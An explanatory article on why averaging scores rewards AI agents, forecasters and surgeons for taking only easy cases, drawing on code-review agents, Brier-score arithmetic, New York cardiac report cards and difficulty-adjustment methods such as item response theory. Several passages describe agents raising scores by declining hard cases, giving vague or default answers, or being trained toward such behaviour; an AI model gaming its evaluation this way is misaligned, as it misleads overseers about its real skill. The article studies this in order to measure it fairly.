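# Scoring AI agents' judgments across several attributes without rewarding easy decisions

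## Why do easy decisions raise an agent's score?

An AI agent is a system that makes decisions or takes actions, often in several steps and with tools such as a web search or a code editor. Agents now review software, answer research questions and forecast events. People who rely on an agent, or are choosing between two, usually score a few hundred or a few thousand decisions and compare the averages. An average depends on both the agent's skill and which decisions are scored, so an agent that decides only easy matters can earn a better average than a more skilled agent that decides everything.

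A *case* is one thing the agent has to decide about, such as a question, a patient or a proposed change to a program. The agent's *judgment* is the decision it makes or the probability it states, given the information it has at the time. The *outcome* is what later happens or turns out to be true. An *attribute* is a quality of a judgment that is scored separately, such as correctness, use of evidence, or calibration (whether events the agent gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time). A *scoring rule* is a function that turns a judgment and an outcome into a number.

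Some scoring rules give forecasters a reason to misstate what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 under this rule, and one who says 5% averages 0.80. A *proper scoring rule* prevents this because stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Under the logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses, where higher is also better, the honest forecaster averages −0.45 and the other −0.54.

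### Two agents that review software

Suppose two agents review the same 1,000 proposed changes to a program, of which 800 are routine and 200 are hard. For each change, an agent can approve it, reject it, or pass it to a human. Agent A decides all 1,000, while Agent B decides the routine ones and passes the hard ones to a human.

| | Routine changes (800) | Hard changes (200) | Average over decided changes |
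|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 760 right (95%) | 130 right (65%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |
| Agent B | 744 right (93%) | passes all to a human | 744 of 800 (93%) |

B has the higher average by four points. Yet A is better on the routine changes, which are the only ones where a direct comparison is possible, and it also gets 130 hard changes right. (It gets 70 hard changes wrong, and a human might have done better on those. Whether A should have decided them is a fair question, but B's 93% does nothing to answer it.)

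Skipping the hard changes would raise A's score more than perfecting its work on routine ones. If A never made a mistake on a routine change, it would get 930 out of 1,000 right, which would only match B's score. If A passed on the hard changes, as B does, its average would rise from 89% to 95% without any improvement in its judgment. A case lowers an agent's expected average whenever the agent's chance of getting it right is below its average so far. An agent at 93% would therefore lower its expected average by taking a case it had a 90% chance of getting right.

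Meta runs a system that works much like agent B. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, which approves and merges low-risk code changes by itself and sends riskier ones to human reviewers. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

RADAR admits most kinds of change only if a separate model gives them a low enough risk score, and that model separates risky changes from safe ones sharply. Adams and colleagues describe, as an illustration, a setting in which the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the other 90% would have incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's rate, whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned to RADAR at random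 and that their comparison is not a causal estimate. RADAR's figures are decent evidence that Meta could automate the easy part of its reviewing without visible damage, but they only weakly support the claim that RADAR reviews better than a human would review the same changes.

### The same fault in probability scores

Easy decisions improve an agent's score even when the agent states probabilities and is graded by a proper scoring rule instead of a count of right and wrong answers. The most common such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

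Take an event with a true probability *p*, and a perfectly informed forecaster who states exactly *p*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not happen and the score is *p*². The expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

A forecaster who states an event's true probability *p* has an expected Brier score of 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for a 10% event. Nobody can expect a lower score on those events without information that changes the probability. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* gives the expected score for a forecaster who states some other probability *q* as (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term measures the forecaster's error. The second depends only on the event's probability, so a forecaster can reduce it only by picking a different event.

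Differences in the second term can easily outweigh differences in the first. The forum post *A complaint about using average Brier scores* points out that a forecaster facing a 10% event has to state more than 50% before their expected score is worse than that of a perfect forecaster of coin flips. Even a dreadful forecast of 45% has an expected score of about 0.21, which is better than the coin forecaster's 0.25.

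Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, the floor affects which one scores better. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin flips averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. The second forecaster wins with the lower score because even perfect predictions of the rare events could improve the first one's score on those questions by only 0.0475 each.

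A forecaster who wants a low average can get one by skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone whose average is *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, that means skipping everything between 10% and 90%. They also show that some forecasts worsen the average whichever way the event turns out. For the same forecaster, any stated probability between 30% and 70% does this, because the best possible score on it is above 0.09. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on a given question by stating their honest probability, but the rule doesn't govern which questions they answer. Some forecasting evaluations therefore subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty, as in the adjusted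 Brier score from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Comparing A and B on equal terms likewise puts A ahead.

### Four ways to an easy record

An agent can end up with a record of easy decisions because someone assigns it easy cases, because it chooses them, because it declines hard ones, or because it makes a hard case easy by giving a vague or default answer. A score can encourage all of these except the first, because the agent doesn't control which cases it is assigned.

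Agents' scores are still hard to compare when the agents are assigned different kinds of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from five coding agents. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation may look better than a more capable one that builds features. Devin had the lowest overall acceptance rate, at 61.6% against 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex. It was ahead of Codex on changes to tests, 64.7% to 59.6%, but that difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Codex led on bug fixes by 83.0% to 45.6%, so the mix of tasks cannot explain the whole gap between them.

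The evaluator's choice of which pull requests to include can also change how agents rank. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers the full set of 33,596 pull requests from which Pinna and colleagues took theirs. GitHub Copilot ranks last in that set, with 43% of its requests merged. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed requests, from projects with permissive licences, on which someone other than the creator had commented. In that subset, Copilot's merge rate is 68% and Devin ranks last.

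Users of forecasting platforms normally pick their own questions, so they could improve their raw Brier scores simply by selecting easier ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) avoids ranking users by these scores for this reason. *A complaint about using average Brier scores* gives a first-hand account of being put off forecasting anything highly uncertain after a forecasting tool was added to a team's chat. People who write the questions can also improve scores by making the questions easier. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes a hypothetical rival platform that copies a question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030 and changes the year to 2020. The answer becomes nearly certain, and everyone's score improves.

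When an agent declines some of its assigned cases, the evaluator can work out its *coverage*, the share of assigned cases that it decides (80% for agent B), but when an agent chooses its cases freely, there may be no list of assigned cases to measure against. *MuninAI* (2026), which tests an agent framework for research groups, reports both coverage and errors. Without the framework, the system answered 84.4% of the questions and got 51.8% of its answers wrong. With it, coverage fell to 62.8% and the error rate to 10.4%. Dropping hard questions may explain some of that improvement but not all of it, because the number of right answers per 100 questions, which can't be calculated without coverage, rose from about 41 to about 56.

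Sometimes an agent should decline. *MuninAI* also includes questions about fabricated references, where the only good response is to decline. The systems in *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates the agent and its human reviewers as one system, are meant to pass cases to a person. Whether an agent is declining cases or has been assigned easy ones depends on what counts as the agent. The language model inside RADAR receives only changes that earlier filters let through, so it is assigned easy cases, while RADAR as a whole declines the rest.

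The oldest well-documented default answer is "no tornado". In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been correct 98.2% of the time. That forecaster would have scored higher than Finley while missing all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley had predicted. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult forecasts, even though tornadoes were very rare.

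Vagueness can have a similar effect in written answers. *OpenHuEval* (2025), a test of language models on Hungarian subjects, counts an answer as "not attempted" if it leaves out part of the reference answer but contradicts none of it. Vague answers therefore don't lower the share of attempted answers that are correct, one of the test's measures, though they do lower its combined score. Training can encourage similar behavior. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained on factual precision alone became 24.7 percentage points more precise, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with those of the original model. Some of its facts were barely relevant to the question. When the reward also covered relevance, the model kept nearly all of the gain in precision and won 54.4% of comparisons.

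### Noisy outcomes and several attributes

The problem is easy to see in the software example because the table separates routine changes from hard ones and marks each decision right or wrong. Real records rarely come in that form. Outcomes don't reliably show whether a decision was right, since an unrelated outage may follow a sound approval and a careless approval may do no harm for years.

This noise hides differences in skill far more than differences in case mix. If each decision is treated as an independent draw, A's two-point lead on routine changes has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a cautious analyst would attribute it to chance. (Both agents reviewed the same 800 routine changes, so comparing them change by change would be a more sensitive test.) B's four-point lead in the overall average is about three standard errors, so the same analyst would accept it as a finding.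 Collecting more cases reduces the noise but not the effect of case mix, which makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

Brier scores show the same disproportion. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) considers two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by about 0.1. Over 100 questions, a gap of up to 0.02 between their average Brier scores could plausibly be due to chance. Replacing 13 of 100 coin-flip questions with events that have a 10% chance of happening would improve a perfect forecaster's expected average by about the same amount. Errors in recording outcomes make small differences even harder to detect. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated way of settling forecasting questions, a range that includes the two-point real difference between A and B on routine changes.

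An easy case tends to raise an agent's scores on many attributes together, so scoring several attributes doesn't by itself prevent easy decisions from being rewarded. RADAR's changes had fewer reversals and incidents, and closed faster. Simple, low-risk changes would probably do better on all three measures under any competent reviewer, so the three results may not be separate evidence of good judgment.

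An extra attribute, such as calibration, can even favour the default answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing useful. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This second forecaster knows much more but is worse calibrated. The second forecaster does get a better Brier score, roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better), but a small change in the mix of cases would outweigh a gap of that size.

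Separate scores help more when each covers cases where a particular habit fails. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks on which an agent should act with tasks on which it should hold back, so an agent that always acts fails one task in every pair. In *VEHBench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, a model must propose a design, ask for missing information or declare the task infeasible. The score for proposing is the share of suitable tasks on which the model proposes a design, multiplied by one minus the share of unsuitable tasks on which it does so. A model that always proposes a design scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

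## Do people avoid hard cases when their results are scored?

Surgeons and forecasters can often choose their cases, as can an AI agent that is free to pass work to someone else. The richest evidence on how scoring affects that choice comes from heart surgery, because New York State has published death rates for heart surgeons' patients since the early 1990s. Several studies have tested whether surgeons responded by turning away the sickest patients. The findings conflict, but some studies measure which patients get an operation at all, while others measure which surgeon performs it.

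### How New York scores its heart surgeons

The published death rates cover coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses blood vessels from elsewhere in the patient's body to route blood around blocked heart arteries. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) describes how the rates became public. In December 1990, the *New York Times* printed a death rate for every hospital in New York State that performed the operation. The state health department had not planned to release figures for individual surgeons, but *Newsday* sued for them and printed them a year later. From 1992, the department published both hospital and surgeon rates every year, leaving out surgeons with fewer than 200 operations in three years.

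A raw death rate would make surgeons who accept very sick patients look bad. New York therefore uses *risk adjustment*, the medical name for difficulty adjustment, which makes scores comparable between people with different mixes of easy and hard cases. A statistical model uses recorded risk factors, such as kidney failure, to estimate each patient's chance of dying. Adding up these chances for all of a surgeon's patients gives the surgeon's expected number of deaths. Dividing observed deaths by expected deaths gives the *observed-to-expected ratio*, and multiplying that ratio by the state's average death rate gives the risk-adjusted rate.

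Take two imaginary surgeons with 200 patients each, in a state where 3% of bypass patients die.

| | Patients | Observed deaths | Raw death rate | Expected deaths | Observed/expected | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon X | 150 at 1% risk, 50 at 8% risk | 5 | 2.5% | 5.5 | 0.91 | 2.7% |
| Surgeon Y | 200 at 1% risk | 3 | 1.5% | 2.0 | 1.50 | 4.5% |

Y has the lower raw death rate because all of Y's patients are low-risk. The model expected only two of them to die, though, and three did, so Y has the worse adjusted rate. (With so few deaths this could easily be chance, since a single death moves Y's ratio by 0.5.)

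If the model's estimates are right, a surgeon gains nothing on average by refusing high-risk patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) discusses three reasons why surgeons might refuse them anyway. One is that surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the database. Suppose X is exactly as good as the model assumes, but can see that half of the 50 patients at "8%" face a 12% risk and the other half 4%. If X declines the patients at 12%, the model predicts 3.5 deaths among the remaining patients, while the true expectation is 2.5. X's ratio then falls, on average, from 1.00 to 0.71, even though X's surgery hasn't improved.

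Weak surgeons have a further reason to avoid sick patients. If they do almost as well as strong surgeons on healthy patients but much worse on sick ones, operating only on healthy patients hides the difference. Surgeons may also fear bad luck, because a few unexpected deaths can ruin a reputation and an unusually good year does less to improve one. But chance affects an observed-to-expected ratio less than this fear implies. If the model's estimates are right, chance alone gives Y's ratio a standard deviation of about 0.70 and X's only about 0.41, because X has more expected deaths to divide by.

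### Who got an operation

Surgeons' results can't show whether they turned patients away, because the patients they refused are missing from the data. Dranove and colleagues therefore started with heart attack patients, whom doctors can hardly select because nearly all who survive long enough go to a hospital. Bypass surgery is a common treatment after a heart attack, but it is usually elective, so doctors have a choice about who gets it.

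Dranove and colleagues used data from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, on about 1.77 million heart-attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients between 1987 and 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing its own results in late 1992, with changes in other states over the same years. They measured how sick patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before treatment.

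Between 1990 and 1994, the average prior cost for bypass patients fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed level elsewhere. For heart-attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states, 8.5% and 9.4%. Bypass patients in the two states had therefore become healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart-attack patients had not become much healthier. In a fuller analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals, the report cards reduced the average severity of bypass patients' illness by roughly 4% to 5%.

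Among heart-attack patients, this shift came mostly from extra operations on healthier people. The chance of bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and patients who had not been in a hospital the year before accounted for the whole increase. When Dranove and colleagues used only three neighboring states for comparison, they also found that the chance of surgery fell by about one point among sicker patients.

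Sicker patients got less angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the blocked artery from inside. Their rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 8.8%. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, on a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. Deaths also rose in one version of the analysis, but in the other the increase was not statistically significant.

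The report cards covered only bypass surgery, so surgeons protecting their scores can't easily explain the fall in angioplasty. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of sick patients. Something else might have changed in the two states during those years, although sicker patients still had more complications when the analysis gave the two states their own time trend. The study also measured illness coarsely, by hospital costs in the year before the heart attack, and about 70% of patients had none. The study is good evidence that the mix of bypass patients changed, but weaker evidence about why.

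Dranove and colleagues then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, the group used in earlier studies that credited New York's report cards with saving lives. They also found an apparent benefit, with deaths within a year of surgery falling by about one percentage point, but they attribute the fall to healthier patients rather than better care. The policy therefore looked successful when they counted only people who had the operation, even though it looked like a failure among the sicker people who might have needed it.

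### Who operated on the riskiest patients

Scoring can also change which surgeon a sick patient gets, sometimes for the better. Zhang retells how a New York hospital's most skilled surgeon was booked up with planned operations, so most urgent and difficult ones went to two surgeons without good training in adult heart surgery. After the report cards came out, the hospital hired another surgeon to take over some of the planned operations, gave its best surgeon more time for difficult ones, and asked the other two to stop doing bypass surgery.

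Zhang argues that scoring hospitals encourages them to give the riskiest patients to their best surgeons, because this can lower the hospital's death rate. Scoring surgeons, Zhang argues, may discourage this, because a surgeon with a personal score to protect may not want those patients. Zhang could test this in New York, where hospital scores came out before surgeon scores. The study covered 10,282 bypass operations between 1986 and 1993 on people who had arrived through the emergency department after a heart attack, and so had little chance to choose their surgeon. Zhang examined whether risky patients got surgeons with lower risk-adjusted death rates than other patients in the same hospital did, and how this changed after each kind of score came out.

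Across the whole state, Zhang found no effect of either kind. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, risky patients moved toward better surgeons after the hospital scores. The gap in death rates between surgeons who treated risky patients and those who treated other patients shifted by about 0.2 points in the risky patients' favor. This improvement vanished after the surgeon scores. Zhang suggests that stronger competition between hospitals in the two boroughs may explain why only that area responded.

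The Manhattan result deserves some caution. Zhang found it by removing one region after another once the statewide analysis had shown nothing, and searching through subgroups makes a chance result more likely. When Zhang compared Manhattan only with teaching hospitals elsewhere, the improvement after the hospital scores was no longer clear, though the difference between the two periods remained.

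A study of later years found no sign that good surgeons avoided risky patients. Glance, Dick and colleagues (2008), summarized in *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, analyzed more than 50,000 bypass patients treated by 189 surgeons at 33 New York hospitals and discharged between 1997 and 1999. For every ten-point increase in a patient's risk of death, the surgeon's observed-to-expected ratio was 0.034 lower, which indicates slightly better performance. Riskier patients tended to have better surgeons even within the same hospital.

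The difference is small on a scale where a typical surgeon scores about 1, and some of it could come from the risk model. If the model slightly overestimates the risk of the sickest patients, surgeons who take many of them will get better ratios whatever their skill.

Even at face value, the finding is compatible with that of Dranove and colleagues. The later study includes only patients who had surgery, all of them years after New York began publishing surgeons' scores. Its data can show that risky patients who had surgery tended to get good surgeons, but not how many risky patients got no surgery or whether the pattern was stronger before the scores came out. Zhang's study covers the years before and after, but it too includes only patients who had surgery. If weak surgeons avoid risky patients, the risky patients who do get surgery will tend to get it from strong surgeons. Dranove and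 colleagues found something similar between hospitals, with teaching hospitals in the two states treating sicker heart-attack patients after the report cards began.

When a hospital scores badly, patients' own choices can leave it with a harder mix of cases. Zhang cites research by Cutler, Huckman and Landrum on New York hospitals that the report cards had flagged for high mortality. These hospitals lost patients, mainly low-risk ones.

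### Doctors' distrust of the adjustment

Surgeons may refuse risky patients because they believe that accepting them will hurt their scores. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein, cited by Zhang and by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons reported being less willing to operate on risky patients because of the report cards. Of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% reported more difficulty finding a surgeon for risky patients. Doctors' reports are weaker evidence than a count of refused patients, but the two groups' accounts match.

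Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*, have no doubt that some doctors avoid risky patients, and they consider distrust of risk adjustment the root cause. They call the extent of avoidance uncertain and find the evidence more convincing for angioplasty than for surgery. A more recent review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), reports modest improvements in some outcomes and names avoidance as a possible drawback of publishing results.

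Shahian and colleagues argue that the doctors' distrust is largely mistaken. They cite an analysis of 44,918 New York bypass patients from 1990 to 1992, of whom 3,281 had a predicted risk of at least 7.5%. About 16% of the high-risk patients died, compared with 2% of the others, but after risk adjustment the rates were almost identical, at 2.94% and 3.02%. In national data on nearly 500,000 patients from 2008 to 2010, the fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients had 20% fewer deaths than the model predicted (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.80), so their difficult patients did not hurt their scores.

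These figures don't fully rule out the surgeons' worry, because they cover only patients the surgeons accepted. If surgeons turn away patients who look worse in person than on paper, the high-risk patients they accept will tend to do better than the model predicts. The refused patients might still have raised a surgeon's ratio if the surgeon had accepted them.

Surgeons use information beyond a risk score when they decide whom to accept. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* covers one heart unit, where 12.8% of the patients referred for surgery did not have an operation. Many of the patients the surgeons turned down had low scores on a standard risk scale, yet the surgeons thought two thirds of the group were too high a risk. This doesn't show that published results caused the refusals. Surgeons also have good medical reasons to refuse an operation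 that is likely to kill the patient, so a high refusal rate alone isn't evidence of gaming.

Massachusetts is a rare case in which doctors' behavior changed after the state improved its risk adjustment. The state began reporting angioplasty results publicly in 2003. By 2005 the share of procedures on patients in cardiogenic shock, a life-threatening failure of the heart to pump enough blood, had fallen from 2.28% to 1.29%. Late that year the state added a "compassionate use" category to its risk model for the most desperate cases, such as patients who arrived in a coma or needed resuscitation before the procedure. By 2007 the share of shock cases had risen to 1.7%.

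The new category covered only 96 of the 5,588 patients with shock or a severe type of heart attack between 2005 and 2007. About 70% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the rest, and their odds of dying were still about 27 times as high after adjustment for other risk factors. Doctors therefore had reason to fear that the old model would treat them unfairly. The recovery in shock cases may have had other causes, since there is no comparison state, but its timing fits the idea that doctors had been avoiding cases for which they expected too little credit.

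A generous adjustment also gives hospitals a reason to describe their patients as sicker than they are. In Massachusetts, expert reviewers upheld 71% of the 128 claims for the compassionate-use category in 2009. In New York, the recorded share of bypass patients with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6% between 1989 and 1991. Some researchers suspected that hospitals were exaggerating, while others attributed most of the increase to new definitions and to underreporting in the first year. A developer could similarly overstate how many of an agent's cases are hard.

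### Which questions forecasters choose

Forecasters who pick their own questions usually have less at stake than surgeons, and there is less evidence on how they choose. *An IRT forecasting model*, a paper on estimating skill when people answer different questions, treats it as safe to assume that forecasters prefer questions they find easy or know something about. The assumption is plausible and matches the previous section's account of a forecaster who stopped answering uncertain questions, but it is not a measurement.

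Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, tested whether good and bad forecasters select questions differently. They took a statistical model that estimates skill from people's forecasts and added data on which questions each person chose to answer. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, so the added data could improve the model's estimates of skill.

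This result is about how many questions people answered, so it doesn't show whether they chose hard or easy ones. Evaluators still have a reason to record unanswered questions, since people who answered few tended to be weaker forecasters. Merkle and colleagues add that a score based on their model could encourage participation. But forecasters who knew about such a score might answer more questions just to look skilled, which would make the number of answers a weaker sign of ability.

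### What carries over to AI agents

The difference between treated patients and all patients also matters for AI agents, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An agent's average improves when hard cases go elsewhere, whoever diverts them. An evaluator can detect this by following every case that might have reached the agent, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart-attack patients. For the code-review agents in the previous section, that means recording what happens to all 1,000 changes, including the 200 that agent B passes to a human.

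Surgeons' reasons for avoiding risk apply less well to AI agents. Zhang notes that of the three surgeons with the highest risk-adjusted death rates in New York's 1989–1991 report card, two soon gave up bypass surgery permanently and the third moved to a hospital that did few such operations. An agent has no career to protect. But if developers use the score in training, they strengthen whatever behavior raises it, including declining hard cases. Buyers who choose among several agents by average score can produce a similar result without any training, because they will tend to choose agents that decline more hard cases.

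Distrust of the scoring system also needs a different explanation in an agent. Surgeons hear about the system from colleagues and newspapers, and may change what they do even if they misunderstand it. An agent that no one is retraining can respond to a scoring rule only if it has information about the rule, for example from its instructions. Experiments on language models vary this information. The companies that build agents do have reputations and income at stake, and they often decide which cases their agents take, so they resemble New York hospitals more than agents resemble surgeons.

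Like the surgeon, an agent may have information about a case that is missing from the model used to adjust its score. For example, an agent that has read a whole software change might notice a problem that isn't reflected in a risk estimate based on the change's size and type. If the agent declines such changes, its adjusted score can improve in the same way as surgeon X's.

Zhang's distinction between hospital and surgeon scores applies to agents that work with people. When a score covers only the agent's decisions, the developer can raise it by having the agent send hard cases to human reviewers, even if the reviewers handle them worse. If the score also covers the reviewers' decisions, sending them a case helps only if they are likely to do better than the agent.

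Evaluators of AI agents can also give a declined case to a copy of the agent in a test environment, require a decision, and check whether it is right. With surgeons, nobody knows how the patients they turned down would have fared in an operation, and operating just to find out would be unethical.

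## How can the difficulty of a case be measured and taken out of the score?

New York's surgeons treat different patients, so the state has to predict each patient's risk from recorded facts. Evaluators of AI agents can likewise predict a case's difficulty from a description, but they can also measure how long the case takes a skilled person. Or they can give the same case to several agents, or to an agent and a human, and see who gets it right.

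### Subtract a reference's result

The simplest method compares the agent with a *reference*, which is a forecaster, agent or group whose result on the same case serves as the standard. The adjusted score is the average, over all the cases the agent decides, of

agent's score − reference's score.

Suppose a human reviewer also checks the 1,000 software changes from the first section and is right on 90% of the routine ones and 55% of the hard ones. Agent A decides all 1,000 changes, and agent B decides only the 800 routine ones.

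| | Right decisions | Reviewer's right decisions on the same changes | Difference | Difference per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 890 of 1,000 | 720 + 110 = 830 | +60 | +6.0 |
| Agent B | 744 of 800 | 720 | +24 | +3.0 |

B has the higher raw average, but A beats the reviewer by twice as much per change.

Subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the reference's removes the part that no forecaster can control. For an event with true probability *p*, that part is *p*(1 − *p*) in both expected scores, so it cancels. If the forecaster states *q* and the reference states *r*, the forecaster's expected advantage is (*p* − *r*)² − (*p* − *q*)². Against a reference that is ten percentage points off, a perfect forecaster gains 0.01 on both a coin flip and a 10% event, so picking the more predictable event no longer helps.

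This method needs a reference result for every case the agent decides, and it assumes that a point gained over the reference is worth the same on any case. The scores also depend on the choice of reference. If the reviewer were right on 75% of the hard changes, A would be only 20 decisions ahead of the reviewer over 1,000 changes, or 2.0 per 100, and B would lead again. That ranking would make sense if this reviewer handles the changes the agents don't decide, because A would be deciding hard changes worse than the reviewer does, but it would be misleading if the evaluator wanted to know which agent is more skilled.

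When two agents decide the same cases, subtracting a reference score from each case shifts both averages by the same amount and can't change their order. Other comparisons with a reference can change it. Prophet Arena, a platform that scores language models' forecasts of events traded on prediction markets, also reports how much a person would earn by betting on each model's probabilities at market prices. *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* (Li, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model is much better at sports and another is slightly better at finance. The first has the better Brier score, but the second earns more because market prices are already accurate on sports and less so on finance.

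Each forecaster can also be compared with the others on the same question, as in one of Metaculus's scores. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues try a version that also divides by the spread of the group's scores on each question. A forecaster with a bad Brier score can still get a good standardized score if most others did worse.

### Estimate agents and cases together

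Often no single reference has decided every case. An evaluator can then fit a model in which

score = agent effect + case effect + chance.

The model finds the agent effects and case effects that best match all the scores at once. It can compare agents that share only some cases, or none, as long as other agents link them through shared cases. In this invented example, three agents have average scores out of 100 on four groups of cases.

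| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Raw average | Agent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 90 | 70 | | | 80 | 0 |
| Agent D | | 60 | 40 | | 50 | −10 |
| Agent E | | | 55 | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| Case effect | 90 | 70 | 50 | 60 | | |

C and E have no cases in common, but both can be compared with D. C scores 10 points more than D on group 2, and E scores 15 points more than D on group 3, so the model's estimate for E is five points higher than for C. C's raw average is 20 points higher only because C has easier cases. Indirect comparisons like this accumulate error: if each gap with D has a standard error of 3 points, the gap between C and E has a standard error of about 4.2.

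According to Merkle and colleagues, the links are secure if everyone answers at least one common question or if some people answer all the questions. They suggest giving new forecasters a few practice questions that everyone else has already answered. This is easy with AI agents, since an evaluator can run every new agent on the same fixed set of cases. ForecastBench, which tests language models as forecasters, relies on a statistical model of agent and question effects.

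Data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament show how much the choice of cases can matter. Merkle and colleagues took 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions, hid 30% of their forecasts, and tried to predict the hidden ones. For this group, a model that used only which question was being answered explained about 15% of the variation, while one that used only who was answering explained about 5%.

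In the software example, the model estimates that A is two points ahead of B, which is their gap on the routine changes. The 200 hard changes don't affect this estimate, because only A decided them. The model also implies that B would be right on 63% of the hard changes, two points below A's 65%. The data don't test this figure, which follows from the method's main assumption that one agent's advantage over another is the same number of points on every case.

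That assumption can't hold for every kind of case. If A is right on 95% of routine changes, another agent can be at most five points better on them, but it could easily be ten points better on the hard ones.

### Use item response theory

Item response theory, which researchers developed for school tests, replaces points with a scale that has no ceiling. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability and each case a difficulty:

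P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

An agent whose ability equals a case's difficulty has a 50% chance of judging the case correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units higher.

To apply this to the software example, treat all routine changes as equally difficult and set their difficulty to 0. A's 95% then corresponds to an ability of 2.94, and B's 93% to 2.59. Since A is right on only 65% of the hard changes, their difficulty must be 2.33. The model then predicts that B would be right on 56.5% of them, because

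1 / (1 + exp(−(2.59 − 2.33))) ≈ 0.565.

A two-point gap on routine changes becomes 8.5 points on hard ones. If B had decided all 1,000 changes, it would have got about 857 right, compared with A's 890. These estimates still extrapolate from routine work, and sampling error in the two agents' routine results alone gives a 95% range of about 46% to 66% for B on the hard changes.

The Rasch model also shows why easy cases are a poor test of skill. A case provides P(1 − P) units of information about an agent's ability, where P is the agent's chance of getting it right. For A, that is 0.0475 on a routine change and 0.2275 on a hard one. If the evaluator already knows how difficult each kind is, A's 200 hard changes provide more information about its ability than its 800 routine ones (45.5 against 38).

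Adaptive tests therefore give each agent the cases it has about an even chance of solving. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agent Psychometrics* on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They first predicted each new agent's ability from results for the same language model and the same *scaffold*, the tools, prompts and other software around the model. This prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks, but the advantage was gone by about 40 tasks. Agents in an adaptive test get very different cases, but the evaluator picks them, and the statistical model used for scoring adjusts for their difficulty.

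When agents decide the same cases, the Rasch model ranks them by the number they get right, as a raw average does, so a hard case counts no more than an easy one. Difficulty affects the ranking only when agents decide different cases.

A second version of the model adds a *discrimination* parameter, *a*, for how sharply a case separates strong agents from weak ones:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty))).

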